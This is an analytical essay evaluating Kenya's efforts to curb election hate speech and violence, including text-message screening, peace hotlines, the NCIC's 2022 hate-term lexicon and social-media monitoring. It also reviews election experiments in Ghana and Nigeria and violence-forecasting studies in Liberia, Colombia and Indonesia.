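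The Bowmans conclude that Kenyans largely cooperated with the effort to keep the peace, and that hate speech by text declined between 2008 and 2013. The evidence for the decline is weaker, because there was no similar survey in 2008 for comparison and recipients decided for themselves what counted as hate. Some had deleted offensive texts or would not repeat them, possibly for fear of trouble. The poll also asked only about election day, which was peaceful in 2007 too. The killing that year began three days after the vote, so the weeks of the court case in March 2013 would have been a better test.

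The study also can't show whether people sent no threats because they feared prison or because they had no wish to threaten anyone. Either way, Safaricom's screening explains little of the result, because most of the texts came from family and friends and weren't screened.

The collected texts show how badly a word filter would have done. One said that the electoral commission was under pressure to rig the vote. It contained no threat or flagged word, but such texts can still lead to violence. In the 2007–08 crisis, a false rumour of Odinga's arrest spread by text and led to riots. Another text, a peace message, was full of violent words. It urged Kenyans to cut a cake if they had to cut something, and to shed a chicken's blood if they had to shed blood. A filter looking for threats would probably have let the first text through and stopped the peace message.

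### From text messages to Facebook

IHRB's *Digital Dangers* (2013) concluded that hate speech "appears to have largely left SMS" for social media. This would be displacement, and people had clear reasons to switch. By 2013, sending a political bulk text required an ID, a signature and two days' notice, and the state could trace a registered SIM card. A Facebook post needed none of this and could be in any language. Facebook acted mostly on complaints, after people had already seen the post. A complaint about a comment on a page could go to the page's administrator, who might be the person encouraging the hatred.

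Proving that hate speech moved from texts to the internet would take a fall in hateful texts, a rise in hateful posts and some sign that the same people had moved. The Bowmans' study is tentative evidence of the fall. Umati's counts began only in the autumn of 2012, so they can't show how much hatred was online before the rules, and nobody traced individual senders. The growth of internet use, from 3 million Kenyans in 2007 to 16.4 million, could also explain a rise in hateful posts. Safaricom's rules applied to parties and their agents, while most of the dangerous posts came from ordinary citizens. If people did move, SIM registration and the threat of prison are more likely causes than the screening of bulk texts.

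A control can still be useful when it displaces the speech it blocks. Gathura puts Kenya's Facebook users at only two million, while a text could reach almost any phone, so hatred that moved to Facebook probably reached fewer people. Umati could also read some of it there, but could not have read private texts. The regulator, the Communications Authority of Kenya, later extended the rules for texts to social media in its *Guidelines on Prevention of Dissemination of Undesirable Bulk and Premium Rate Political Messages* (2017), which are still on its list of sector guidelines.

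### Peace before debate

Kofi Annan and the head of the electoral commission praised Kenya's media for their conduct in 2013. Bruce-Lockhart (2023) reports, however, that critics called the media "supine" and "mute" and accused them of promoting peace at all costs when they should have been investigating the disputed results. Kenyan journalists conducted no exit polls. The Nation's Murithi Mutiga called the whole peace effort the "peace industry". Benesch writes that after Odinga went to court, many of his supporters came to associate the word "peace" with doing nothing and with support for Kenyatta.

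The same complaint applied to the text rules. Kenyatta and Ruto were facing charges at the International Criminal Court, and a rival's text saying so could have counted as an attack on an individual. Land was at the root of much of Kenya's violence, so it was both a legitimate election issue and a dangerous one. IHRB warned that criminalising many kinds of speech leads the public to expect many prosecutions, and that the resulting pressure can lead governments and companies to restrict legitimate views. Henry Maina of the free-expression group Article 19 told IWPR, "We are pushing this thing of hate speech too far."

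Defenders of the caution could argue that the danger was real. Communal violence had killed hundreds of people in the year before the vote. In late September 2012, news broke that the MP Ferdinand Waititu had told a rally that all Maasai must leave Kayole, a district of Nairobi, and three Maasai died in the clashes that followed. This is a strong reason to act against calls to expel or attack people, though no text filter could have stopped Waititu's speech at a rally. It is a much weaker reason to hold up a text on land rights or avoid hard questions about the vote count. Bruce-Lockhart, in an article listed in Free Speech Debate's *Content related to Kenya*, argues that peace and critical coverage should not exclude each other.

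Concern about Safaricom's closeness to the state has continued since the election. After deadly crackdowns on protesters, civil-society groups wrote an open letter, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre publicised, demanding transparency about how the company shares customers' data with the police.

### Answering messages instead of blocking them

Sisi ni Amani ("We are Peace"), a Kenyan charity, used text messages to answer rumours. About 65,000 people in more than 20 places had signed up for the free service by the election, and Safaricom gave the charity support in kind. Shah and Brown (2014) describe the method in *Programming for Peace*. Staff and residents first mapped "behaviour chains", the steps by which, for example, a rumour of cattle theft grows into an attack. Focus groups then wrote texts that might interrupt each step, and a strategist from the advertising agency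 Ogilvy & Mather helped refine them into templates.

The charity sent a peace text only when its field team reported a real problem. The team verified the report, adapted a template and tried it out on people from different sides of the conflict to make sure nobody would find it partisan or alarming. Headquarters then approved it. Most texts took about 15 minutes from start to finish, compared with up to 48 hours for Safaricom's vetting. Events that prompted messages included long queues in the Mathare slum and an explosion in Nairobi. When the team confirmed that people were arming in Dandora, another poor part of the city, it also told the government's early-warning committee, which contacted the police.

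In the weeks around the election, the charity sent over 680,000 texts. Its staff did not have to find the person who started a rumour or prove that a law had been broken. A mistake also did less harm, since an unnecessary call for calm doesn't silence anyone. The texts could still do harm by seeming to take sides, and when "peace" became a partisan word, the charity held forums in Nairobi to work out how to talk about justice too.

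The evidence that the texts prevented violence is thin. Of 7,347 subscribers who completed a survey by text, 92% said the messages had helped to keep the peace. These respondents were about a ninth of all subscribers, had chosen to sign up and to reply, and had a chance to win phone credit. In a separate telephone survey, more than 40% of the 62 people who had experienced violence and received a text thought the messages had helped to prevent violence. Shah and Brown accept that the answers may be biased but maintain that this does not compromise an impact evaluation. It does, because the charity surveyed only subscribers, and their answers can't show whether their neighbourhoods were calmer than others.

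## Kenya's peace hotline and AI-assisted monitoring, 2010 to 2022

Sisi ni Amani texted only people who had signed up, but anyone in Kenya could text a warning to the Uwiano Platform for Peace, a national hotline. According to The Communication Initiative's *Uwiano Platform for Peace*, three organisations launched the platform in July 2010, weeks before a referendum on a new constitution, with support from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP): the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC); PeaceNet Kenya, a network of civil-society groups; and the National Steering Committee on Peacebuilding and Conflict Management, a government body that coordinates peace work.

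Uwiano was meant to close several gaps that the Waki commission had found in 2007. The police commander in Eldoret had investigated only formal reports, so Uwiano took reports from anyone, free of charge. Warnings had also got lost between agencies, so Uwiano brought state bodies and civil-society groups together to read the same messages. To respond, it relied partly on peace committees, in which local people try to settle disputes before they turn violent. One model for these committees was in Wajir, in the north-east, where Dekha Ibrahim had brought women together in the 1990s to stop fighting between clans.

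### From a message to a response

In 2010, a Kenyan who expected trouble could text 6397 or send an email. Staff at the steering committee or PeaceNet read each message and sorted it into one of six categories: threats, hate speech, incitement, coded messages, positive messages and general information. If a message seemed to need action, they phoned the sender and then local officials to check whether it was true. Volunteer monitors in places with a history of violence also sent in reports.

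By the 2022 election, the hotline number was 108, and local situation rooms in Mombasa, Kisumu and Isiolo fed reports into the national one. *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023) describes how staff verified and combined the reports and sent them to Uwiano's members, mediators and the security services. The response might be a mediation session, extra police patrols, peace messages or a payment from the Rapid Response Funds, money kept ready for quick local action.

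The best-documented single case from that election comes from a parallel system that the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace ran with the NCIC and a Kenyan trust in eight northern counties. Interpeace's *Preventing Electoral Violence Through Early Warning and Rapid Response in Kenya* (2022) describes how 106 monitors reported to three situation rooms, which forwarded incidents to a unit of officials, security agencies and civil-society leaders. On 6 August, three days before the vote, fighting between two Somali clans, the Garre and the Degodia, killed one person and injured five in Konton, a town on the border of Wajir and Mandera counties. The clans had fought before and both counties had hotly contested races for governor, so people feared that the fighting would spread. Mediators from local peace bodies persuaded the clans to set the quarrel aside until the election tension had passed,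 and later negotiated a settlement with compensation payments and formal apologies.

This looks like a success, but the first sign was the fighting itself, so the warning came too late for the six people already killed or hurt and could only help prevent reprisals. A gunfight or a brawl between clans is hard to miss, so detecting it was easier than establishing mediators whom both clans would listen to, which an earlier phase of the project had already done. The monitors detected 21 incidents in all. By October, Interpeace had enabled a rapid response to ten of them and was still following up the rest.

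Peace committees did not have that standing everywhere. Elder and colleagues held discussions in ten counties after the 2013 election and found that people thought well of the early-warning systems. But in some places officials had appointed the district committee without consulting residents, who then regarded it as an arm of the government. People also complained that the programs could not respond to violence outside the weeks around the vote. For *Keeping the peace*, Akpedonu, Lumsdaine and Sow interviewed 19 people, most of them involved in prevention, and found that many of the hot spots in 2013 differed from those of 2007–08. Tana River, for instance, had escaped the earlier crisis but saw serious violence in 2012. Some of the violence also came so late that rapid-response programs would already have closed.

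Uwiano became less active between elections, and its principals met only once in 2021. A member of the 2022 project's staff told Kabongah it was frustrating to find the text line out of operation so close to the vote, and added, "This should never be allowed to happen!" The project got the line working again. But a hotline depends on people remembering the number and trusting whoever answers, and by July 2024 the NCIC was asking the public to text its own line, 1547.

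### The commission's record in court

The NCIC, one of Uwiano's founders, could also investigate hate speech under the 2008 Act. It could not prosecute, so it referred its files to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Very little came of these referrals, and by early 2014 no court had fully tried a hate-speech case. *Dangerous Talk in Kenya*, from the same year, describes a commission struggling with the volume of online hate speech.

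The later figures are better but still small. Kenyans reported 106 hate-speech cases in 2017, and prosecutors took 12 to court. Two months before the 2022 vote, Chief Justice Martha Koome said the courts had concluded 9 of 21 hate-speech cases (Capital FM, *Judiciary has concluded 9 out of 21 hate speech cases*, 2022), though some of the nine may have ended in acquittal. Mosa (2024), in *NCIC probing 43 cases of hate speech, two in court*, reported that the commission had received 67 cases. It was still investigating 43, had two before the courts, had concluded 13 and had settled another 13 by conciliation. These add up to 71, so some cases must have been counted twice. More recently, as the 2027 election approached, the police reported 12 joint hate-speech investigations with the commission in a year (Capital FM, *Kanja reports 12 joint hate speech investigations with NCIC in a year*).

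In *Kenya's National Action Plan Against Hate Speech*, the NCIC admits that the lack of successful prosecutions entrenches impunity, and partly blames a court backlog. In October 2021 the judiciary announced five special hate-speech courts, in Nairobi, Mombasa, Nakuru, Kisumu and Eldoret. In Kenyans.co.ke's *NCIC Commissioner Explains Why No Politicians Has Ever Been Arrested*, commissioner Danvas Makori says that the law's drafters deliberately set the bar for proving hate speech too high, and that an amendment had been stuck for three or four years. In The Standard's *Rights agency faults ODPP for withdrawing high-profile hate cases*, a human-rights body accuses prosecutors of dropping the cases that matter most. The same article mentions the NCIC's proposal to add coded language to the offence.

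A lower bar would help the NCIC convict people who incite violence in coded language, but it would also make the law easier to misuse. Contrary to the Kenyans.co.ke headline, police have arrested politicians under the Act. ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* reports that two years before the 2022 election, the authorities arrested and charged two members of parliament, Johanna Ng'eno and Oscar Sudi, over statements that "insulted" the president and his mother. If prosecutors can use the present definition that way, giving them a wider one is risky.

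With so few convictions, the commission came to rely on publicity. It created a "wall of shame" for politicians who spread hate speech, and could list them before anyone had charged them. One of Kabongah's interviewees in Nairobi believed that this made it harder for politicians to organise violence. That is plausible, since candidates care about their reputations during a campaign and a trial would finish long after it. But the wall also punishes people on the commission's word alone, without a court hearing.

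### The 2022 word list

On 8 April 2022, four months before the vote, the NCIC published a list of hateful terms. The stated aim of NCIC's *Hatelex* is to help identify hate speech in physical spaces and on social media. Wanjohi (2022), in *NCIC Declares Hatupangwingwi, Kihii, Mende and 22 Other Words as Hate Speech*, counted 25 terms. They came from English, Kiswahili, Sheng and the ethnic languages Kikuyu, Kalenjin and Kimeru.

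Parts of the list were useful. For each term, the commission gave a translation, the group it targeted, the group that used it and what it meant in practice. Nairobi News' *'Sipangwingwi' among words banned by NCIC as election period approaches* includes a Kalenjin phrase about uprooting weeds, which refers to eliminating strangers in the community. Kalenjin politicians had used almost the same image before the killings of 2007. An official who did not speak Kalenjin, like the district commissioner for Koibatek at that time, could look up the phrase in the list.

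Other entries were ordinary politics. One was a slogan about securing the votes, which in a country with a history of rigging is at least as likely to be a call for vigilance as a threat. Another was "watajua hawajui", roughly "they will know that they do not know". The most famous was "hatupangwingwi", which the commission translated as "no one can arrange us". The commission itself said the phrase expressed the wish of families and communities long on the margins of power to stop being left out. Many voters shared this complaint about inequality.

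The list's legal force seemed unclear. Mbuthia (2022), in *Hatupangwingwi, Mende, Chunga Kura among words declared as hate speech by NCIC*, reported that the words would now count as hate speech and that using them could bring legal action. Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya*, which defended the commission, described the list as a record of words that people had used hatefully, not a ban on them. The Standard's *Cohesion commission does not have any legal authority to ban words* disputed the commission's power to impose a ban. The distinction would have meant little to a candidate deciding whether to use his own slogan at a rally.

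A lawyers' group, Chama Cha Mawakili, challenged the listing of "hatupangwingwi" and "watajua hawajui" in the High Court within a week, arguing that the decision was irrational and that its timing would favour some political groups. On 14 July, in *Republic v National Cohesion and Integration Commission* (Kenya Law, 2022), Justice A.K. Ndung'u held that the listing affected freedom of speech, so the commission should have followed the law on fair administrative action. The commission had given no public notice, invited no views and told nobody how to appeal. He quashed the listing of both phrases.

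The ruling covered only the two phrases, and the judge did not decide whether they were hateful. In principle, the commission could have listed them again after a proper consultation. The ruling came only 26 days before the vote, so the listing had stood for most of the campaign.

Nation's *Court quashes NCIC decision to ban 'hatupangwingwi' and 'watajua hawajui'* traces the two phrases to a song by the musician Exray that quotes William Ruto, then deputy president and a candidate for president. This made the ban awkward, because a state body had classed a leading candidate's catchphrase as hate speech during a campaign he went on to win. The commission need not have been biased, since it wanted to catch coded speech and a pointed popular slogan looks like code. But a list of phrases can't take account of the speaker or the audience, as Benesch's test does.

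### Listening to social media

The word list soon had a second use in a 2022 United Nations project on early warning for the election. The project received $1 million from the UN's Peacebuilding Fund and about $560,000 from Germany. UNDP and the UN human rights office managed it, and the NCIC was the national partner. Part of the money went to a consortium called MAPEMA (Swahili for "early"), which monitored social media. Its members were Code for Africa, a civic-technology organisation; AIfluence, which organises campaigns by social-media influencers; and Shujaaz, a media company for young people.

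Code for Africa first merged the NCIC's lexicon with its own, producing a list of 169 words and phrases by its count (CfA, 2022). It also mapped 15,980 candidates and other people or organisations involved in the elections, and found that 6,199 of them, about 39%, were on social media. Software then gathered posts, and analysts used the lexicon and a watchlist of political actors to find the relevant ones. They sent cases to the NCIC, the social-media companies and fact-checkers, and wrote regular reports on trends. The commission's own monitoring unit received training and phones for following WhatsApp groups. In 2013, Umati's team had feared that dangerous speech would move to WhatsApp.

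Kabongah and UNDP both credit this work to artificial intelligence. It is unclear how much of it was AI in a strict sense, because Kabongah names only word lists, watchlists, tools for collecting posts, and dashboards. Code for Africa calls the lexicons "key in flagging content", and a system that relies on word lists repeats any mistakes in them. If "hatupangwingwi" was among the terms Code for Africa took over, the software would have flagged people quoting a hit song. Neither the evaluation nor the project's accounts give the share of flagged posts that analysts rejected, which would show how well the filter worked.

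MAPEMA found somewhere between 800 and 950 cases, but nobody has published the number of removals. The headline result was more than 800 toxic posts removed, and Kabongah writes in his summary that the AI tools led to the identification of over 800 cases that various agencies eventually "brought down". His own table of results, however, lists the 800 as cases identified by September 2022. Of these, 240 were false or misleading information, 126 went to relevant organisations and 60 were under investigation by the NCIC and the Director of Public Prosecutions. UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023) raises the total to 947, with the same breakdown, and says the technology companies took down "some" of the cases. The commission's chief executive, Skitter Ocharo, also spoke of withdrawing some of the messages.

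MAPEMA's count is surprisingly low, since Umati's six monitors had recorded 5,683 statements by hand when far fewer Kenyans were online. Hate speech had surely not fallen sixfold. MAPEMA probably counted only cases that its analysts thought worth passing on, while Umati counted every statement that met its test. Whatever the reason, such totals are not a reliable measure of how much hatred there was.

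Fact-checking reached far more posts. Project partners shared about 300 fact checks with the technology companies, and Facebook used them to label over 550,000 posts as misleading, or about 1,800 posts per check. This is the one place where software clearly multiplied human work, because a person had to judge each false claim only once and the platform then labelled the copies. A wrong label also does less damage than a wrong removal, because the post stays up. It is unknown whether the labels made Kenyans less likely to believe the posts.

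The influencers had mixed success. The project paid people with modest followings to spread calls for calm, and AIfluence's group reached 8.5 million social-media users. But some people grew tired of the messages after the vote, and when the electoral commission announced the results, some influencers dropped the campaign and began demanding justice. As in 2013, calls for peace had come to sound like requests to accept the result.

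### Seventy percent, or ninety

Kabongah's main claim is that Uwiano dealt with most of the incidents people reported. In the body of his evaluation, he writes that Uwiano reported over 200 conflict incidents and that 70% "were addressed". In the summary, he writes that the project "effectively managed" over 90% of reported incidents and that conflicts decreased as a result. The two statements cannot both describe the same set of incidents. The table compares these figures with others from UNDP.

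| What was counted | Incidents | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Uwiano alerts in 2017, the baseline | 94 | 70% |
| UNDP's target for 2022 | – | 90% |
| Kabongah, main text | Over 200 | 70% |
| Kabongah, summary | Not given | Over 90% |
| UNDP, July to September 2022 | 215 | 164 (76%) |
| UNDP, all reports through the situation room | Over 400 | 80% |
| WhatsApp group of peace workers around election day | 114 | 77 (68%) |
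| Isiolo county's warning centre | 25 | 23 (92%) |

Kabongah's two figures match the 2017 baseline and the 2022 target almost exactly. He may have copied them from the project's planning documents, or the match may be a coincidence. The 76% is the most trustworthy number in the table because it comes with a numerator, a denominator and dates. By that figure, the platform missed its target but did slightly better than in 2017 with more than twice as many reports, which is creditable.

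The larger difficulty is that "addressed" covers many kinds of response. For online cases, UNDP includes counter-messages and investigations. For offline cases, the responses ranged from dialogue to police patrols, so a patrol that arrived after a fight and a mediator who prevented one would both count. The figure is useful because it measures whether officials acted on reports, which they failed to do in Uasin Gishu in 2007, but it can't show how much violence the responses prevented.

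There is also no support for the claim that conflicts decreased. Alerts to Uwiano rose from 94 in 2017 to at least 215 in 2022, probably because the revived hotline and its monitors heard about more of what was happening, rather than because violence more than doubled, so the number of reports doesn't show whether conflicts increased or decreased.

The false-alarm rate and recall are also missing. Uwiano's staff verified reports before sharing them, so somebody must know how many turned out to be rumours, but the evaluation does not report it. Kenya had an unusual chance to estimate recall, the share of actual incidents that Uwiano recorded, in 2022. Uwiano covered all 47 counties and Interpeace's monitors worked separately in eight of them, so comparing the two lists would have given a rough estimate. If Uwiano had also recorded 14 of Interpeace's 21 incidents, for example, its recall in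 those counties would have been about two-thirds. The estimate would probably be too high, because the NCIC was a partner in both systems and may have passed reports from one to the other, but it would still have been useful.

### Asking the people who did the work

To judge whether the project reduced violence, Kabongah interviewed officials and partners, held 12 group discussions with over 120 people, mostly beneficiaries, and ran an online survey. The survey went to people who had worked under the project, namely the influencers and "digital disruptors" who had spread its messages and the researchers who had carried out its opinion surveys. He doesn't give the number of respondents, but every percentage he reports is consistent with 66.

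On that basis, 41 of the 66 said the project had contributed "very much" to reducing violence, and nobody chose "not much" or "not at all". Sixty said it had improved coordination. Their answers are some evidence of better coordination, because they could see for themselves whether the groups were talking to each other. But they were no better able than anyone else to judge the project's effect on violence. They knew that the election had been fairly calm and that they had worked hard for that, and they were asked to connect the two.

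Kabongah writes that the project's theory "proved valid" because respondents universally perceived a correlation between the project and the peaceful transfer of power. A single election can't show a correlation, since there is only one project and one outcome. He does warn elsewhere that the views of partners and beneficiaries may not represent those of Kenyans in general.

Kabongah also scored the project's output generously. UNDP planned ten monthly early-warning reports for 2022, and the project produced five. His table records this as "exceeded target", apparently because he also counted the seven opinion surveys, for a total of twelve. The project also produced half the planned number of weekly reports around the vote, which he recorded as a partial achievement.

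Kenya's 2022 election was largely peaceful. Ruto won narrowly, there was chaos at the national tallying centre, and Odinga again took his case to court. Gunfire stopped the transport of ballot papers in one Wajir constituency, but there was no violence on the scale of 2007–08. The project may have helped, but so may many other things. When Elder and colleagues asked Kenyans why 2013 had passed without mass violence, the most common answers were memories of 2007–08 and fear, including fear of the police, who were out in unusual numbers. They also noted that calmer elections in Kenya have tended to follow violent ones, as 2002 followed 1997. Isolating the project's effect would have required a comparison between places. The NCIC gave grants to ten civil-society organisations, mostly in hot spots. If it had drawn up a longer list of equally worrying areas and chosen by lot which ones received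 grants, the rest would have served as a comparison group.

### Two experiments on election violence

Researchers have run experiments of this kind elsewhere in Africa. In Ghana's 2012 election, the political scientist Joseph Asunka and his co-authors worked with a domestic observer group that could not cover every polling station. They chose the observed stations at random, and also randomly varied the share of sampled stations that observers covered in each constituency (about 30%, 50% or 80%). A simple comparison of observed and unobserved stations would show less cheating where the observers were, but not whether the cheating had stopped or moved to other stations. Varying the coverage helped separate the two. If cheating had moved, unobserved stations should be worse in constituencies with higher coverage, because party activists had fewer other places to go.

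Polling stations with observers had less fraud and less violence, but some of both had moved to stations without observers. Fraud moved in areas that one party dominated, where the party had the local networks to rearrange its plans. Violence moved in competitive areas, perhaps because sending a few young men to a different station takes less organisation. This is much stronger evidence of displacement than exists for Kenyan hate speech, where nobody traced people from text messages to Facebook. Displacement could also lead a program to report success honestly but wrongly. If Uwiano's monitors saw violence fall in the places they watched, some of it might have moved to towns without a monitor.

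The economists Paul Collier and Pedro Vicente tested an anti-violence campaign before Nigeria's 2007 election, which was violent. The charity ActionAid held town meetings, staged popular theatre and went door to door with materials urging people to vote against violent politicians. Collier and Vicente compared 12 places that received the campaign with 12 that did not, across six states. They interviewed residents before and after the election and had local journalists keep diaries of violent incidents. In the campaign areas, people felt safer and more able to resist intimidation, and more of them voted. The journalists' diaries also recorded less intense violence, which is important because the diaries don't depend on the opinions of people who had just attended the meetings. With only 24 places, a few bad incidents could still have changed the result a lot.

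Both studies are better evidence that outsiders can reduce election violence than anything from Uwiano or MAPEMA. But neither tests early warning, in which someone has to spot a sign of a coming attack, check it and persuade the police to act on it. The Ghanaian observers deterred people by being present, and the Nigerian campaign changed what voters were willing to put up with.

Testing those steps would be harder, because it would be unethical to ignore half of the credible warnings as an experiment. A program could still answer every warning and randomise which places receive resources it cannot provide everywhere, such as extra monitors, a local situation room or rapid-response money. It would then need a measure of violence from someone other than its own monitors, as in Nigeria, because places with more monitors would otherwise appear more violent.

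## Forecasting local violence in Liberia

Researchers in Liberia tested their forecasts with that kind of independent check. In 2012 they published forecasts of which towns and villages would see violence. Interviewers then went back to every community, including those the researchers had expected to stay quiet. Unlike Umati and Uwiano, the researchers could therefore count the cases of violence they had missed.

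*Predicting Local Violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2014) covers murders, rapes, riots and mob justice in 242 communities. It studies local violence in general rather than election violence in particular, though Liberia held a presidential election between the last two surveys. Blattman recalled on his blog that the three were already studying a program to settle village disputes when a foundation offered to fund their survey if they would try forecasting too. In an earlier post, he wrote that he had been almost sure the forecasting would fail.

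### The surveys and the models

Liberia had come out of two civil wars in 2003 with weak courts and a badly equipped police force, and small disputes could spread. In Voinjama, the largest town in the study, the killing of a girl in 2010 led to a protest, then accusations against the town's Muslim traders, then riots that killed four people.

County officials had nominated the communities for the dispute program because they seemed more prone to disputes than others. The sample therefore provides little evidence about ordinary Liberian villages, but police would probably start with a similar list of communities.

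Interviewers visited in early 2009, at the end of 2010 and in early 2013, and asked local leaders about the previous 12 months. A community counted as violent if its leaders reported at least one of seven things:

- a violent strike or protest
- a clash between tribes
- a murder
- a rape
- a serious fight with weapons
- an attack on a suspected witch
- a trial by ordeal, in which a suspect might have to endure a heated machete on the skin

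The team followed up reports with longer interviews. By this measure, 90 communities were violent in 2008, 42 in 2010 and 40 in 2012.

In the first two rounds, interviewers also surveyed about 20 residents in each community. The researchers turned all these answers into 56 risk factors, such as population, ethnic mix, crop failures, mobile coverage and the share of residents who called other tribes violent.

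The researchers tried four kinds of model. A logit, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, gives every factor a weight. A lasso is a logit with a penalty on large weights that pushes most weights to zero. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and this one used 1,000 trees. A neural network passes weighted combinations of the factors through a layer of intermediate units, and this one had only five units.

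The researchers trained models to predict which communities were violent in 2010 from their 2008 risk factors. They tuned the models by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the communities and predicting violence there from the rest. They then used the tuned models and the 2010 risk factors to forecast violence in 2012, and published the forecasts before the last survey. Publishing first was important because they had run over 30 million versions of the models. With that many versions, some will fit past violence by luck, but a lucky fit is unlikely to predict violence that nobody has recorded yet.

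The team made some small technical changes after the 2012 data came in, so the test was not perfectly clean. Before the last of these changes, the lasso caught 85% of the violent communities, with 3.9 false alarms for each one. Afterwards it caught 88%, with 4.5 false alarms for each one.

### What 88% meant

The lasso model used only five of the 56 factors and flagged 35 of the 40 communities that were violent in 2012, a recall of 88%. But it also flagged 157 communities where leaders reported no violence. In total it flagged 192 of the 242 communities in the sample (79%), and only 18% of those flags were correct.

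The base rate of violence was 16.5%, so 192 communities chosen at random would include about 32 violent ones on average. The lasso model identified three more than that. A random selection would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

Much of this was deliberate. IPA's *Predicting Local Violence in Liberia*, a summary by the research organisation that ran the surveys, explains that a false alarm might waste a police patrol, while a miss might lead to deaths. So the researchers chose the threshold that caught the most violence in the 2010 data while still classifying at least half of the communities correctly. For the lasso, that threshold was a predicted risk of 14.5%. Flagging a community with an 85.5% chance of staying peaceful makes sense if a miss is at least about six times as bad as a false alarm (0.855 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 5.9).

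The threshold worked less well in 2012 than in the trial run. The lasso flagged 79% of communities, up from 63%, and its accuracy fell to 33%, well below the 50% the researchers wanted. Forecasting peace everywhere would have been 83% accurate, according to the paper. Survey answers had changed a lot since the trial run. For example, the share of residents who called other tribes violent, one of the lasso's five factors, had risen from 30% to 65%, which may have raised risk scores in many places at once.

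The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a fairer measure of the model because it does not depend on one threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violent community has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The lasso scored 0.65, so it ranked such a pair correctly about two times in three. That is better than chance and about as good as early models of civil war between 2000 and 2010, but predictions made at the low threshold used little of this information.

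The journal version, *Predicting local violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2017), supports this more modest reading. It reported AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the definition of violence, and its abstract no longer mentions the 88%.

### A stricter rule

The 2014 paper also tested the simplest forecast, that communities with violence in 2010 would have it again in 2012. This flagged far fewer places, which shows the tradeoffs of a stricter rule. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of communities.

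| Forecast for 2012 | Flagged | Violent communities caught, of 40 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everywhere | 242 | 40 | 202 | 17% |
| Lasso | 192 | 35 | 157 | 18% |
| Logit | 168 | 37 | 131 | 22% |
| Random forest | 146 | 26 | 120 | 18% |
| Neural network | 121 | 25 | 96 | 21% |
| Same places as in 2010 | 42 | 15 | 27 | 36% |

The recurrence rule had twice the lasso's precision and raised 27 false alarms instead of 157, but it missed 25 violent communities, while the lasso missed five. All 25 had been quiet in the previous survey, so a police force that relied on the rule would have had no warning in most of the places where violence occurred. The lasso must have caught at least 20 of those 25, which is the best argument for using a model.

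The recurrence rule would have an AUC of about 0.62, only slightly below the lasso's, and it does not need a survey of 56 risk factors. But it did less well one round earlier. Of the 90 communities that were violent in 2008, only 20 were violent again in 2010, a precision of 22%. In all, 42 communities were violent in 2010, so the rule missed 22 of them.

The logit outperformed the lasso in every column of the table, although its AUC in the trial run on 2010 data was 0.49, no better than chance. An agency that sensibly chose its model by past performance would have rejected the logit, which turned out best. The test included only 40 violent communities, so the differences between models may be mostly noise.

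Collective violence, meaning violent protests and clashes between tribes, is the category closest to election violence, and the forecasts for it were much worse. Only seven communities, under 3% of the total, had any in 2012. A lasso model trained on this category alone caught four of them with 126 false alarms and had an AUC of 0.48. A lasso model trained on the other kinds of violence had more cases to learn from and ranked communities better, with an AUC of 0.70. It caught six of the seven, but because collective violence was so rare, it also raised 187 false alarms.

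### Patrols and arrests

Suppose the police respond to each flag with a friendly visit. Under the lasso, they would make about 5.5 visits for each violent community they reached, compared with six if they visited every community and 2.8 under the recurrence rule. Compared with visiting every community, the lasso would save 50 visits but miss five violent communities. This is a small gain, but worth having if the survey data already exist.

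A force that can make only 40 visits should not use the lasso's threshold. It could start with places that had recent violence, or with the communities at the top of a model's ranking, though the two communities with the highest lasso scores both stayed peaceful. It could also phone local leaders in the flagged places before visiting and ask whether they saw signs of trouble. Blair and colleagues suggest phone surveys as a cheap way to collect the data, and a call could also help verify the warnings, as Uwiano's staff did.

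Nobody tested the effect of a police visit. If one in ten visits to communities heading for violence prevented it, police following the lasso's forecasts would need about 55 visits to prevent one case. That could still be worthwhile when the alternative is a riot, but less so where people fear the police, as many Kenyans had reason to in 2008.

The forecasts would not justify arrests. Most flagged towns had no violence, and even where violence occurred, the forecast did not show who was responsible. Treating a flag as grounds for suspicion would also be discriminatory because of the factors that raised a town's score. The lasso gave higher scores to larger towns, towns without a dominant ethnic group and towns where more people called other tribes violent, and slightly higher scores to towns where more residents contributed to public facilities.

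The factor with the most weight was whether a minority tribe had a place in the town's leadership, and violence was more common where it did. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that sharing power causes violence, and suggest that towns may share power because they have fought before. An official who misread the finding might push minorities out of local leadership and create the grievance he was trying to prevent. A factor that helps officials decide where to send a patrol can still be a poor guide to what they should change there.

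### More data from Colombia and Indonesia

Blattman called the Liberian study a proof of concept and planned to repeat it with much bigger data. The follow-up study covered Colombia and Indonesia, which have some of the best local records of violence in the developing world. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) concluded that their models reliably found persistent hot spots but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

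The team assembled more than 400 risk factors for Indonesian subdistricts and more than 350 for Colombian municipalities, according to its 2019 working paper of the same title. The violence data came from local newspapers and, in Colombia, also from a network of Catholic priests who reported from remote areas. The models forecast violence one year ahead. A hot spot was a place with at least five incidents in a year. An escalation was an unusually large rise from one year to the next, of roughly five incidents in Indonesia and three or four in Colombia.

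| | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spots: base rate | 13% | 8% |
| Hot spots: AUC | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Hot spots: recall | 61% | 44% |
| Escalations: base rate | 3% | 4% |
| Escalations: AUC | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Escalations: recall | 5% | 5% |

The recall figures are for the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. At that threshold, the hot-spot forecasts were good enough to act on, with a precision of about 77% in Indonesia and 63% in Colombia. It tends to miss events as rare as escalations, but a much lower threshold was no better in practice. The lower threshold caught 96% of Indonesia's escalations but wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the other places, so only about 5% of the flagged places had escalations.

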